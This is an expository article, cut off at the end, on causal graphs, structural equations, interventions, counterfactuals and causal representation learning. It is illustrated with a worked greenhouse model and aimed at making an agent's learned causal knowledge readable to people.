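# Writing learned causal relationships as graphs and structural equations that people can read

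## Causal graphs and structural equations

A causal model describes mathematically what causes what in a system. People can use it to work out what would happen if part of the system were changed, whereas a table of correlations only records which things tend to occur together. Causal models are commonly written as graphs or as structural equations. In a causal graph, nodes are variables and an arrow from X to Y means that X directly causes Y. A set of structural equations has one equation per variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes. Epidemiologists, economists and social scientists write these models by hand to state what they believe about, for example, a disease or a labour market. An artificial agent that acts in an environment also learns something about what its actions cause, but this knowledge is usually stored in the numerical weights of a neural network, which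 people can't simply read. Writing the same knowledge as a graph or a set of equations would let people read it.

The geneticist Sewall Wright developed the notation around 1920, while trying to separate the influence of heredity from that of environment on the coat patterns of guinea pigs. He drew arrows from causes to effects, attached a number to each arrow (a "path coefficient"), and found rules that connect those numbers to the correlations in the data. Wright (1923), in *The Theory of Path Coefficients a Reply to Niles's Criticism*, answered one critic, and Wright (1934), in *The Method of Path Coefficients*, dated the idea to 1918 and complained that people misunderstood its purpose. The modern theory owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and to the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, whose books the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal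 Models* (2018) calls particularly influential. They extended the method beyond Wright's straight-line relationships, which required a definition of "effect" that does not depend on a coefficient in an equation. They based that definition on simulating a hypothetical intervention in the model, an idea that Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, traces to Haavelmo in 1943.

### The greenhouse

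Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse. It controls a heater, whose setting is H, and an irrigation valve, whose setting is V. Three other variables matter: the air temperature T, the soil moisture M, and the day's plant growth G. Each variable measures a departure from its usual level, so H = 1 means one notch above normal. The mechanisms are:

```
T = H + U_T
M = 0.8V − 0.5T + U_M
G = 0.6M + 0.4T + U_G
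```

Opening the valve wets the soil, and warm air dries it. Moisture and warmth both help the plants. The U terms are noise: U_T covers whatever else moves the temperature, such as the weather outside, and U_M and U_G do the same for moisture and growth. The noise terms are independent of one another and average zero. H and V have equations too, H = U_H and V = U_V, which say that the agent picks its settings at random, without looking at anything. (An agent that opened the valve on hot days would need T on the right-hand side of the equation for V.)

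These equations and a distribution over the noise together make up a structural causal model, or SCM. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an SCM as having four parts: background, or exogenous, variables determined by factors outside the model; endogenous variables determined by the model; one function for each endogenous variable; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

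The equals sign in a structural equation marks an assignment, in which the values on the right determine the value on the left. Algebra permits rewriting the first equation as H = T − U_T, which could be misread to mean that the temperature sets the heater. Pearl illustrates the point with a disease and its symptom, and Wright's arrows recorded the direction that the algebra loses. The noise terms also differ from the residuals of a fitted regression line. A residual is an artefact of the fitting and is uncorrelated with the predictors by construction, whereas U_M stands for real factors, such as drainage, that may or may not be correlated with the rest.

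The graph has an arrow into each variable from every other variable on the right-hand side of its equation, and it omits the noise terms. Here the arrows are H → T, T → M, V → M, T → G and M → G. No route along the arrows returns to its start, so this is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). H is a parent of T, and the parents of G are M and T. A variable's ancestors are the variables from which one can reach it by following arrows forward, and its descendants are those one can reach from it. H is an ancestor of G but not a parent, because heating affects growth only through temperature. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Adding evaporation to the model, for example, could replace the arrow from T to M with one from T to evaporation and another from evaporation to M.

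Most of a causal graph's content is in its missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows one, of whatever strength the data show. Pearl counts seven assumptions in a three-variable chain, one for each missing arrow and one for each pair of variables without a hidden common cause. By the same count, the greenhouse graph encodes 25 assumptions, because fifteen of its twenty possible arrows are missing and ten pairs have no hidden common cause. Observational data cannot test these assumptions individually, but together they have testable implications about which variables should be correlated.

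### Which paths carry correlation

A path between two variables is any chain of arrows that connects them without repeating a variable, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path carries correlation depends on the variables between its two ends.

Correlation flows along H → T → M, so a hot heater goes with dry soil. It stops once T is known, because the heater setting then gives no further information about the soil. Correlation also flows along M ← T → G, where T is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated even if neither causes the other. Here M also causes G, so the confounder distorts the measured size of a real effect. Suppose H, V and the three noise terms all have variance 1. A straight line fitted to a long record of moisture and growth then has a slope of 0.41, although the equation for G gives moisture a coefficient of 0.6. The slope is lower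 because moist soil tends to go with cool air, which slows the plants. Comparing only days with the same temperature brings the slope back to 0.6.

The path H → T → M ← V behaves the opposite way. M is a collider on this path, meaning that two arrows point into it, and a collider blocks correlation unless we condition on it. In the greenhouse, the heater and valve are independent because the agent sets them at random. But among days when the soil was at its usual moisture, they are correlated. If the heater was running high on one of those days, the valve was probably open too, or the soil would have been dry. Pearl's illustration is two independent coins that become dependent once a witness reports that at least one of them shows tails.

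The general rule is d-separation. A set S of variables blocks a path if at least one of the following holds:

- the path runs through a non-collider that is in S;
- the path runs through a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S.

If S blocks every path between X and Y, then S d-separates them, and they are independent given S. Knowing the soil moisture does not make the valve irrelevant to growth, even though water reaches the plants only through the soil. Conditioning on M blocks V → M → G but opens V → M ← T → G, because M is a collider on that path. Of two days with equally moist soil, the one with the valve wide open was probably hotter, and heat affects growth directly. Separating V from G therefore requires conditioning on both M and T.

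### The Markov condition and faithfulness

The step from a graph to statements about data rests on the causal Markov condition: given its parents, each variable is independent of everything except its own descendants. An equivalent form says that the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable. For the greenhouse it is

```
P(H, V, T, M, G) = P(H) · P(V) · P(T | H) · P(M | V, T) · P(G | M, T)
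```

A causal Bayesian network is a causal graph with a conditional probability table or density for each variable given its direct causes. It describes each mechanism by these probabilities and omits the equation that produces them.

For an SCM whose graph is acyclic and whose noise terms are independent, the Markov condition is a theorem, but a real system may not satisfy it. If sunshine warms the air and feeds the plants but the model omits it, then U_T and U_G are correlated and the condition fails for the graph as drawn. The usual remedy is a double-headed arrow between T and G to mark the missing common cause. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat the condition as an empirical claim about well-chosen variables, and one of their arguments for it is that randomised trials already rely on it. If a coin flip decides who takes a drug and those who took it recover more often, concluding that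 the drug works assumes that causally unconnected variables are uncorrelated. Nancy Cartwright has objected that the condition need not hold in genuinely indeterministic systems, and Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have defended it for such systems.

The Markov condition implies that certain variables are independent, but it never implies that any are dependent. The converse assumption, faithfulness, is that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph rather than from causal effects that happen to cancel. Faithfulness could fail in the greenhouse example, where temperature raises growth by 0.4 directly and lowers it by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through drier soil. If the direct coefficient were 0.3, the two effects would cancel, and temperature and growth would be uncorrelated despite the arrow between them. *Graphical Causal Models*, a set of online notes, compares such a coincidence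 to an elaborate conspiracy among the distributions, which a change in any of them would generally destroy. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that in linear models the coefficients that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range would violate it with probability zero. Because exact cancellation is still possible, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes faithfulness as a rule of method rather than a truth about causation. Any attempt to infer a graph from data relies on some assumption of this kind.

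### Setting a variable from outside

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose a technician installs a climate unit that holds the air at T = 1 whatever the heater does. The equation for T becomes T = 1, and the arrow from H to T disappears from the graph. The factor P(T | H) drops out of the product of probabilities, and T is set to 1 in the other factors.

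All this assumes that each mechanism can change without changing the others. Pearl calls equations with this property "autonomous" and reserves the term "structural" for them.

Because the model is linear, we can calculate the effect of each of the agent's two controls on G by multiplying the coefficients along each directed path and adding the results. Raising V by 1 raises M by 0.8 and therefore G by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Raising H by 1 raises T by 1, which adds 0.4 to G directly and subtracts 0.3 by drying the soil, for a net gain of 0.1. A grower who saw only the last equation, where the coefficient for temperature is 0.4, would overestimate the heater's effect by a factor of four.

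Observing a variable's value and setting it can lead to different predictions, and a decision-maker who confuses the two can choose badly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency without knowing it. The deficiency makes her likely to eat bananas and likely to get a migraine, but the bananas don't cause migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and 0.12 on days when she does not. If she treats eating a banana as an intervention, which cuts the arrow from the deficiency to eating, the chance is 0.26 either way, so avoiding bananas would not reduce her risk.

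### What would have happened

A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already occurred. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent recorded H = 1, V = 1, T = 1.2, M = 0.5 and G = 1.0. Calculating how much the plants would have grown that day if the valve had been at 2 takes three steps.

1. Recover Tuesday's noise from the record. U_T = 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. U_M = 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.3. U_G = 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.48 = 0.22.
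2. Replace the equation for V with V = 2.
3. Solve the equations again with the same noise. T stays at 1.2, M becomes 1.6 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.3, and G becomes 0.78 + 0.48 + 0.22 = 1.48.

For a future day with H = 1 and V = 2, the noise is still unknown, so the best guess sets it to zero and the expected growth is 1.06. The result for Tuesday is 0.42 higher because factors outside the model raised growth that day. In a linear model, one can get Tuesday's result more quickly by adding 0.48 to the observed growth, but with curved relationships the effect of the valve may depend on the noise. Either way, the calculation needs the equations as well as the arrows.

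No experiment can check the 1.48 directly, because Tuesday cannot be repeated. Pearl makes the same point about medicine, where a patient who died cannot be tested both with and without the treatment. If equal proportions die in both arms of a trial, the drug may still have killed some patients and saved as many others.

### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The first level, association, covers what one should expect after seeing something, written P(y | x). The second, intervention, covers what will happen if one does something, written P(y | do(x)). The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened had things gone differently. It is written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

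| Level | Question about the greenhouse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The soil is one unit moister than usual. How much extra growth should one expect? | 0.41 (all variances 1, as above) |
| Intervention | Somebody makes the soil one unit moister. How much extra growth will follow? | 0.6 |
| Counterfactual | How much would the plants have grown on Tuesday with the valve at 2? | 1.48 |

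Information from a higher level can answer questions at lower levels, but the reverse is not generally true. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the example of a shop that wants to double a price. The shop cannot determine what will happen from its past sales records, because customers may react to the new price in ways the old data never captured. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all SCMs, data from one level leave questions at higher levels undetermined unless one adds assumptions. A causal graph is one way to write down such assumptions. An agent that tries valve settings at random collects second-level information about the valve, but none directly about soil moisture, which it can change only through the valve and the heater.

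Writing an agent's knowledge in this form is useful mostly because a person can then question it without running the agent. A grower who reads the greenhouse graph can object that the valve also cools the air, and point to the missing arrow from V to T. If she buys a heater twice as strong, she changes the first equation and keeps the other two, whereas with only a record of settings and growth she would have to start again. When a crop fails, she can ask whether a different valve setting would have saved it, which she needs to know to assign blame. Bareinboim and colleagues list similar uses of causal knowledge (planning, assigning responsibility, coping with changed conditions) and expect it to help in building safe AI systems. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, connect it with trustworthy and transparent ones. Both works say this in introductory remarks, as a hope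 and not as a finding. The grower's three uses also depend on the written model matching what the agent has learned and containing enough detail for the question at hand. For example, she could not tell from the five arrows alone whether turning up the heater helps or harms her plants.

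## What each form keeps and what it drops

A structural causal model can answer questions at all three levels of Pearl's ladder, but few people want to read fifty equations, and even fewer have the data to write them, so people often use forms that contain less information. A causal Bayesian network replaces each equation with the probabilities it produces. A bare DAG leaves out the probabilities as well, and an equivalence class also leaves some of the arrows without a direction. One can derive each form from the one before it, but not the reverse. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) similarly describes each step down the ladder as a kind of projection. The table shows how each of the four forms handles three questions about the greenhouse.

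| Form | How much would the plants have grown on Tuesday with the valve at 2? | How much growth does one more notch of heat add? | Can the heater affect growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCM | 1.48 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Causal Bayesian network | Cannot tell | 0.1 | Yes |
| Bare DAG | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Yes, but only through air temperature |
| Equivalence class | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

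### From equations to probabilities

A causal Bayesian network of the greenhouse still gives the effect of any intervention if one drops the factor for each variable the intervention sets. But it isn't always easier to read than the equations. With ten levels of moisture and ten of temperature, the network needs a hundred distributions for growth, one for each combination, while the SCM needs one line.

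The network loses the connection between what happened in a particular case and what would have happened in the same case. Suppose a grower picks half her seedlings at random and sprays them against mildew. X = 1 means that she sprayed a seedling and Y = 1 means that it survived. Here are two models of how the seedlings react:

| Kind of seedling | If sprayed | If not sprayed | Share in model A | Share in model B |
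|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the spray | Survives | Dies | 50% | 75% |
| Always survives | Survives | Survives | 25% | 0% |
| Never survives | Dies | Dies | 25% | 0% |
| Responds in reverse | Dies | Survives | 0% | 25% |

Both models give P(Y = 1) = 0.75 under do(X = 1) and 0.25 under do(X = 0), so no trial of the spray, however large, can distinguish them. But they give different probabilities that a sprayed seedling that survived would have died without the spray. In model A the probability is 2/3, because two thirds of the sprayed survivors are responders and the rest would have lived anyway. In model B it is 1, because every sprayed survivor is a responder.

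The trial narrows the answer to a range. If a share d of the seedlings would die with the spray and survive without it, then the two survival rates imply that the share of responders is 0.5 + d, and d can't exceed 0.25. The chance is therefore (0.5 + d)/0.75, which lies between 2/3 and 1, and models A and B give the two ends of that range. A grower who assumes that the spray never kills a seedling can set d = 0 and get 2/3. But some trials don't narrow the answer at all. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment with no average effect, where the survival rate is one half with or without it. For a patient who took it and died, the chance of survival without it is 0 if the treatment affects nobody, and 1 if it saves half the patients and kills the other half.

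The greenhouse equations give a definite answer for Tuesday only because the noise enters them with the same sign at every valve setting. Suppose U_M is symmetric around zero and its sign flips whenever the valve is set above 1.5. This changes no probability in the causal Bayesian network and no experimental result. But with the valve at 2, Tuesday's noise of 0.3 counts as −0.3, so moisture is 0.7 instead of 1.3, and growth is 1.12 instead of 1.48.

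In *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, De Lara (2025) builds three SCMs of a medical dose and a health outcome. In the first, which has additive noise, a patient who does better than most at one dose would also do better than most at any other. In the second, patients' ranking reverses above a certain dose, and in the third, a patient's outcomes at different doses are more loosely linked. All three predict the same results for every trial, so adding a noise term to the end of an equation fully determines counterfactuals that tr
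ials leave open.

Researchers disagree about what to do about this. The statistician Philip Dawid called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" in 2000 and wanted causal analysis to stop at interventions. De Lara agrees that nobody can test them, but points out that definitions of harm, credit and individual fairness depend on them. He proposes writing the counterfactual assumption separately from the testable part of the model, so that an analyst can change one without changing the other. This seems especially worthwhile for a model of what an agent has learned, because a reader could otherwise mistake a convention about noise for part of the agent's knowledge.

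Experiments can estimate some counterfactuals. Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, discuss P(y_x | x′), the outcome under x among cases that would naturally have received x′. An artificial agent could collect such data fairly easily by logging the valve setting its policy picked and then overriding it with a random one. The question about the seedling requires the outcomes of the same case under both settings, which no randomised experiment can sample. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes the practical importance of distinguishing interventions from counterfactuals as in many ways an open question. It also attributes the SCM's advantage to its noise terms being unobserved. A causal Bayesian network could include those terms as extra nodes and make each ordinary variable a deterministic function of its parents, but it would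 then be an SCM.

### From probabilities to bare arrows

If we remove the probabilities too, only the arrows remain. They show which inputs each mechanism has, but not how it works. The arrow from T to M would look the same if warm air wetted the soil, dried it a hundred times less, or mattered only above 30 degrees. The graph also doesn't show whether watering works better in warm weather, whether growth responds within an hour or a week, or whether the noise is larger than every effect. In a blog post on Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why*, Andrew Gelman (2019) describes causal diagrams as "if-then" statements rather than "how much" statements.

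Writing a plus or minus beside each arrow would restore some of this, but often not enough. In the greenhouse, the heater's two effects on growth have opposite signs, and readers need the numbers to tell which is larger. Some arrows have no single sign. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a drug raises survival from 70% to 100% among patients with a natural resistance to a disease, and lowers it from 30% to zero among everyone else. Only a quarter of patients are resistant, so giving the drug to everybody would cut survival from 40% to 25%. The graph correctly has an arrow from drug to survival, but it doesn't show which patients to treat.

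A graph's missing arrows are its strongest claims and the easiest to refute by experiment. There is no arrow from the heater (H) to growth (G), so changing the heater setting while holding moisture and temperature fixed should not change the distribution of growth. One experiment in which it did change would refute the claim. An arrow is harder to refute because the effect may be too small to detect. Someone checking a graph should therefore start with the pairs of variables that have no arrow between them.

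A graph also needs a caption, because the same drawing can stand for different assumptions. In an example from Yang and Bareinboim, a person's diet affects both body-mass index and cholesterol. If the graph is an ordinary Bayesian network, it means only that the two outcomes are independent among people on the same diet. If it is a causal Bayesian network, it also implies that assigning a diet has the same result as observing people who chose it, and that changing someone's cholesterol would not change their diet. A counterfactual reading further implies that how a person's body-mass index would respond to each diet is independent of how their cholesterol would respond. The stronger readings allow a graph to be used for more questions, but they are harder to test.

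A bare DAG is still useful because data can restore much of what it drops. If there are no hidden common causes and every combination of values occurs, one can estimate the distribution of each variable given its parents from a long record of the greenhouse in ordinary operation. Combining those distributions with the graph restores the causal Bayesian network, which is enough to answer every question about interventions.

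### From one graph to several

The same record is much less useful to someone who doesn't already have the graph. Two graphs fit the independences in the greenhouse data, and they differ in the direction of the arrow between the heater and the air. If all the noise variances in the original model are 1, replacing T = H + U_T with an equation in which temperature sets the heater, H = 0.5T plus noise, gives exactly the same joint distribution. Under that model, turning up the heater would not affect the plants.

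The data do determine the directions of the other four arrows. The valve and the temperature are independent but become dependent when we condition on soil moisture, which happens only if both point into M. The arrow between M and G must point from M to G, because otherwise the valve and growth would be uncorrelated. The arrow between T and G must then point from T to G, or the graph would have a loop. This equivalence class is usually drawn with four arrows and a plain line between H and T. Anyone who knows that the agent chose the heater settings at random can turn that line into an arrow from H to T, but the data don't include how the settings were chosen.

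Equivalent graphs can predict very different effects from the same intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues compare the chain X → Z → Y with its reverse, in models where each variable is a noisy copy of the one before. If each link makes an error 10% of the time, both chains produce the same distribution of observations. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain, but leaves that probability at 0.5 in the reversed chain. An equivalence class can also have many more than two members. When an arrow joins every pair of variables, there are no independences to distinguish one ordering from another, so five variables have 120 equivalent graphs and ten have about 3.6 million.

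### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples are instances of the causal hierarchy theorem, the general result by Bareinboim and colleagues mentioned earlier. It states that a higher level of the ladder almost never "collapses" to a lower one. A higher level collapses to a lower one if every SCM over the same variables that matches the true, data-generating SCM on the lower level also matches it on the higher level. If interventions collapsed to observations, for example, one could read all causal effects off correlations.

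"Almost never" here means with probability zero when an SCM is drawn at random from any smooth distribution. If we group SCMs by their answers to all counterfactual questions, we can represent each group as a point in a finite-dimensional space, and the points where any level collapses have zero volume in that space. The theorem assumes little beyond variables with finitely many values and mechanisms that don't form loops.

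Observations alone never determine the effects of interventions. If the variables are correlated, a rival model can reproduce the correlations with one hidden cause that drives all of them, even though no variable affects any other. If the variables are all independent, a rival model can contain an effect that does not show up in the observations. The effects of interventions do determine counterfactuals in some exceptional cases, such as systems in which the relationships are deterministic. These cases have zero volume, but people build such systems on purpose. In chess, the position and the move determine the next position, so someone who knows what every move does also knows what a different move would have done, at least until the opponent replies.

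The theorem guarantees only that some higher-level question can't be answered from data without added assumptions, such as a causal graph. Other higher-level questions may still be answerable from data alone.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures in bits how much information is missing. One of its constructions, when built with 21 binary variables, has a root and two layers of ten, with up to a hundred arrows from the upper layer to the lower. Without intervention, all 21 variables are 0 together or 1 together, whichever of those arrows exist, so the same observations fit 2^100 different graphs. Setting one variable in the upper layer to 0 forces the variables it points to to be 0 and leaves each of the others in the lower layer equally likely to be 0 or 1. Ten such interventions, one for each upper-layer variable and each repeated often enough, therefore show which of the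 hundred possible arrows exist.

This is a worst case, and it depends on variables that never differ from one another in ordinary operation. If the noise terms are independent, every combination of values can occur, and the reader knows the graph, the number of missing bits stays below a constant however large the system is. Counterfactuals are harder, because Emadi also constructs systems in which knowing the result of every possible intervention still leaves a gap in the counterfactuals. That gap grows with the number of variables, and in some systems with the square of that number.

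### Feedback

A DAG drops the numbers, and it also can't contain loops. The greenhouse agent sets its valve at random, but a sensible agent would open the valve when the soil is dry. Moisture and the valve would then affect each other, forming a loop.

One fix is to unroll the graph in time, with a separate copy of each variable for every time step. Moisture at nine o'clock affects the valve at ten, which affects moisture at ten, and no arrow runs backwards. The graph is a DAG again and now shows delays, but it is much larger. If the agent acts hourly, one day of the greenhouse takes 120 nodes and 166 arrows, including one from each hour's moisture to the next hour's valve and another to the next hour's moisture. If every hour works the same way, the graph can show two consecutive hours with a note that the pattern repeats, but the reader then has to work out effects that span more than two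 hours. Unrolling also fails if the valve reacts faster than the time step, because the loop then fits inside a single hour.

The alternative is to keep the loop and use the equations to describe where the system settles. Suppose that on a day of average temperature, M = 0.8V + U_M and the valve follows V = −0.5M + U_V. Solving the two together gives M = (0.8U_V + U_M)/1.4, so a disturbance that would have dried the soil by one unit dries it by only 0.71. Multiplying coefficients along a path once, as in a DAG, doesn't give this result because the effect keeps going round the loop.

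Some loops have no solution. If the valve opens as the soil gets wetter, with V = 1.25M + U_V, the equations reduce to M = M + 0.8U_V + U_M. No value of M satisfies this unless the noise terms cancel, in which case every value does. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) describes other problems with cyclic models. A model that has a unique solution may not have one after an intervention. The independences that d-separation predicts may not hold, and the arrows may give a misleading picture of what an intervention will change.

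Bongers and colleagues also define a class of "simple" SCMs that avoid these problems. In a simple SCM, the equations for any subset of the variables have exactly one solution given the rest. Even then, a reader generally has to replace d-separation with σ-separation, which implies fewer independences (linear and discrete models are among the exceptions). So a cyclic graph stays as small as the original, but a reader needs equations that it doesn't show to know whether to trust its arrows.

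### Hidden common causes

A DAG also can't show a common cause outside the model, so people add two-headed arrows. Bareinboim and colleagues use an example with two dice to show why an ordinary arrow isn't enough. A player sees only the sum and the difference of the dice. A sum of 2 implies a difference of 0, but misreporting the sum wouldn't change the difference. Leaving out an arrow would wrongly imply that the two numbers are independent, and drawing an ordinary one would wrongly imply that one number causes the other.

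When a graph contains a two-headed arrow, the graph and a record of observations may no longer be enough to determine the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues give two SCMs with the same graph, in which X affects Y and a two-headed arrow also joins them. Both produce the same observations, but setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 1/8 in one model and 5/8 in the other. Some effects can still be computed in graphs of this kind, but readers need a formal procedure, not just the drawing, to tell which ones.

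The reader also can no longer assume that conditioning on a variable's parents makes it independent of all the other variables it does not affect. In one six-variable graph in the same work, a variable has only one parent, but this independence requires conditioning on three variables.

Ancestral graphs go further and omit the hidden variables, while still recording which observed variables can be made independent. They allow at most one edge between two variables, and the edges have different meanings from those in a DAG. An arrow from X to Y means that X causes Y, possibly through other variables. A two-headed arrow means that neither causes the other. A plain line marks a dependence that comes from how the data were selected, for instance by logging only the days with normal soil. (In a graph of an equivalence class of ordinary DAGs, a plain line means that the direction is unknown.) When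 the data leave one end of an edge undecided, a small circle usually marks that end.

If unrecorded sunshine affects both air temperature (T) and plant growth (G), the ancestral graph of the greenhouse has an extra arrow from the heater (H) to growth, although the heater still works only through air temperature. The arrow is there because H and G remain dependent whichever recorded variables we condition on. The path H → T → G is open unless we condition on T, but conditioning on T opens the path through sunshine, where T is a collider. The arrow from T to G looks the same as before and doesn't show that sunshine now confounds it. A grower who read this graph as an ordinary DAG would conclude that the heater affects the plants directly, perhaps by drying their leaves.

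### Arrows that exist only in some contexts

Suppose that the irrigation tank sometimes runs dry. Let W = 1 when it holds water and W = 0 when it is empty, so that

```
M = 0.8·W·V − 0.5T + U_M
```

When the tank is empty, the valve has no effect on the soil. The DAG still has arrows from V and W into M, because it includes an arrow if the influence exists in any context. Someone who applies d-separation to this graph therefore can't learn that the valve and the soil are independent when the tank is empty. The missing arrows are still correct, but more influences can be absent at a given moment than the graph shows.

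One can draw a separate graph for each context, with the arrow from V to M present in one and absent in the other. Each graph is easy to read, but the number of graphs doubles with every two-way switch, so a greenhouse with a tank, a window and a night mode needs eight. Differences between two nearly identical graphs are also hard to see. One can instead keep a single graph and label the arrow "only if W = 1". This saves space, but the reader must check the labels along a path to tell whether it carries an effect, and must check them again for each new context.

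The direction of an arrow can depend on the system's mode. In an electric car, the motor turns the wheels when the driver accelerates, and the wheels turn the motor during regenerative braking. The graph for each mode has no loop, but combining them creates a loop that never occurs in the car. Labeling each arrow with its mode can rule out the loop, but the combined graph is then a DAG only if the reader takes the labels into account.

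## Choosing the variables and merging them

So far, the variables in the greenhouse example have already been named. An agent running a real greenhouse might receive a camera image of a million pixels every minute. Nobody can read a graph with a million nodes, and an arrow between two pixels would mean little, because the same pixel can show a leaf at one moment and the wall behind it the next. The agent has to turn the images into a few variables, such as air temperature and soil moisture, before it can draw a useful graph.

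The simplest way to choose variables is to have experts name them and supply an instrument or code that measures each one. CausalXRL, a method for explaining the actions of trained agents, starts from expert-chosen features. The nodes have names from the start, but the graph can't contain anything the experts didn't think of. If the agent has learned to react to condensation on the glass and nobody listed condensation as a variable, the influence of condensation will look like noise or like a link between two other variables.

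Another method is to train a concept encoder, a neural network that learns from images people have labelled "dry soil" or "wet soil" and then predicts labels for the rest. This suits quantities that people can see but not easily measure. The variables take their names from the labels, but the network may be responding to something that is only correlated with them. If most of the images labelled "dry soil" were taken at midday, the node called "dry soil" may partly measure brightness, and closing the blinds would then appear to make the soil wetter.

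Causal representation learning infers the variables from the raw observations, without the experts' list or the labels. In *Toward Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) reviewed the ideas from causal inference behind this approach and related them to open problems in machine learning, such as transferring knowledge to new situations. Researchers usually assume that some latent (unobserved) variables z produce each observation x through a fixed function g, so that x = g(z). The learning algorithm receives only x and searches for an encoder that maps x back to z.

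### Why watching is not enough

Suppose the images depend on only two latent variables, the heater setting H and the valve setting V, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Define A = (H + V)/√2 and B = (H − V)/√2. A and B are also independent and normal with variance 1, and they determine the images just as H and V do, so no number of images can distinguish one pair from the other. But turning up the heater changes both A and B, so a graph with A and B as nodes would mix two separate controls.

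*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this. For any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to re-encode them so that every new variable depends on every old one while the images keep exactly the same distribution. The result holds for uniform distributions as well as bell curves, even though a simple rotation of uniform variables would be detectable. The proof covers only independent latent variables, but Locatello and colleagues expect something similar for dependent ones.

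The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible g, but real images might have structure that a method could exploit. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images whose true variables they knew. The random seed and the tuning mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without using the true variables. All six methods were variants of one architecture, the variational autoencoder, so the experiment is weaker evidence about newer methods than the theorem is.

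Passive data is sufficient under some extra assumptions. If the two dials had end stops, H and V would fill a square, whereas A and B would fill a diamond, so the shape would reveal the tilt. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to show that passive images are enough when g is a polynomial and the range of each variable doesn't depend on the values of the others. Temperature and moisture in the greenhouse may well fail that condition, because one affects the other.

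### What interventions add

Suppose the technician's climate unit holds the air at one temperature for a week. Everything in that week's images varies except what depends on temperature alone. Ahuja and colleagues therefore require one of the encoder's outputs to stay constant across all the images from that week. This constraint can be applied without knowing which variable the technician fixed, or at what value.

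The proof has two steps. The first assumes that g is a polynomial that never maps two different states to the same image, and that the learned decoder, which turns the encoder's outputs back into images, is a polynomial of the same degree. Each output must then be a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant. The true and learned decoders must produce the same images, so with one latent variable z and degree two, for example, the output ẑ and its square must both be at most quadratic in z. If ẑ were quadratic, its square would have degree four, so ẑ must be linear in z.

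In the second step, one output stays constant while the other variables move freely. If that output gave any weight to those variables, it would move with them, so it must be the temperature, apart from an unknown shift and scale. Repeating this with one intervention per variable recovers all of them. The argument assumes nothing about the graph, but the variables must be able to vary separately, so it fails if, for example, one is an exact function of the others.

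The guarantee is weaker under weaker assumptions. For smooth functions that aren't polynomials, Ahuja and colleagues get an approximate result, which requires several interventions on each variable. If an intervention only nudges a variable, as the heater does to the air, they recover blocks, in which an output may still mix the variable with a few others. Even this weaker result requires the nudge to make the variable's range independent of at least some other variables.

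An agent rarely has a technician to hold things still, but it does know what it did. BISCUIT, a method that Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, built for robots and similar agents, uses the record of actions without being told which variables each action affects. It assumes that every latent variable has two mechanisms, one for when the agent is interacting with it and one for when it isn't. Suppose one switch raises the first of two variables by 1 on average and another switch raises the second by 1. Across the four combinations of switches, the average of each variable takes two values. The average of their sum takes three (0, 1 and 2), so no single on/off switch can account for it, and the learner can reject the sum as a variable. The full theorem needs the following assumptions:

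- each image determines the values of all the variables;
- variables affect one another only from one time step to the next, with no hidden common causes;
- no two variables always respond to the agent together;
- the effect of an interaction varies enough, either with the variable's own value or with the previous state.

In favourable cases, the number of different actions required grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. Eighteen variables could need as few as six actions, compared with at least 37 for an earlier method by Yao and colleagues. Because all the arrows run forward in time, independence tests can then recover the graph.

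Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT in a simulated kitchen with 18 variables, such as whether the microwave was on and where the plate was. On average, the best-matching output explained 96% of the variation in each true variable, compared with 48% to 63% for three other methods. BISCUIT had trouble separating the egg from the plate, probably because the agent can hold only one of them at a time and the two can't occupy the same place. In a second simulator, the same touches affected a cube's position, rotation and velocity, so the researchers scored them as a single variable. The researchers could check the outputs this way because the simulators gave them the true variables, which they wouldn't have in a real kitchen.

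A learner can also use images of the same scene before and after a random, unknown intervention. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022) proved that such pairs are enough under mild assumptions. Ahuja and colleagues classify these pairs as counterfactual data, the third level of Pearl's ladder, because both images share the same noise. Two photographs taken a second apart, with only the valve changed in between, might approximate such a pair.

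### What "up to" leaves

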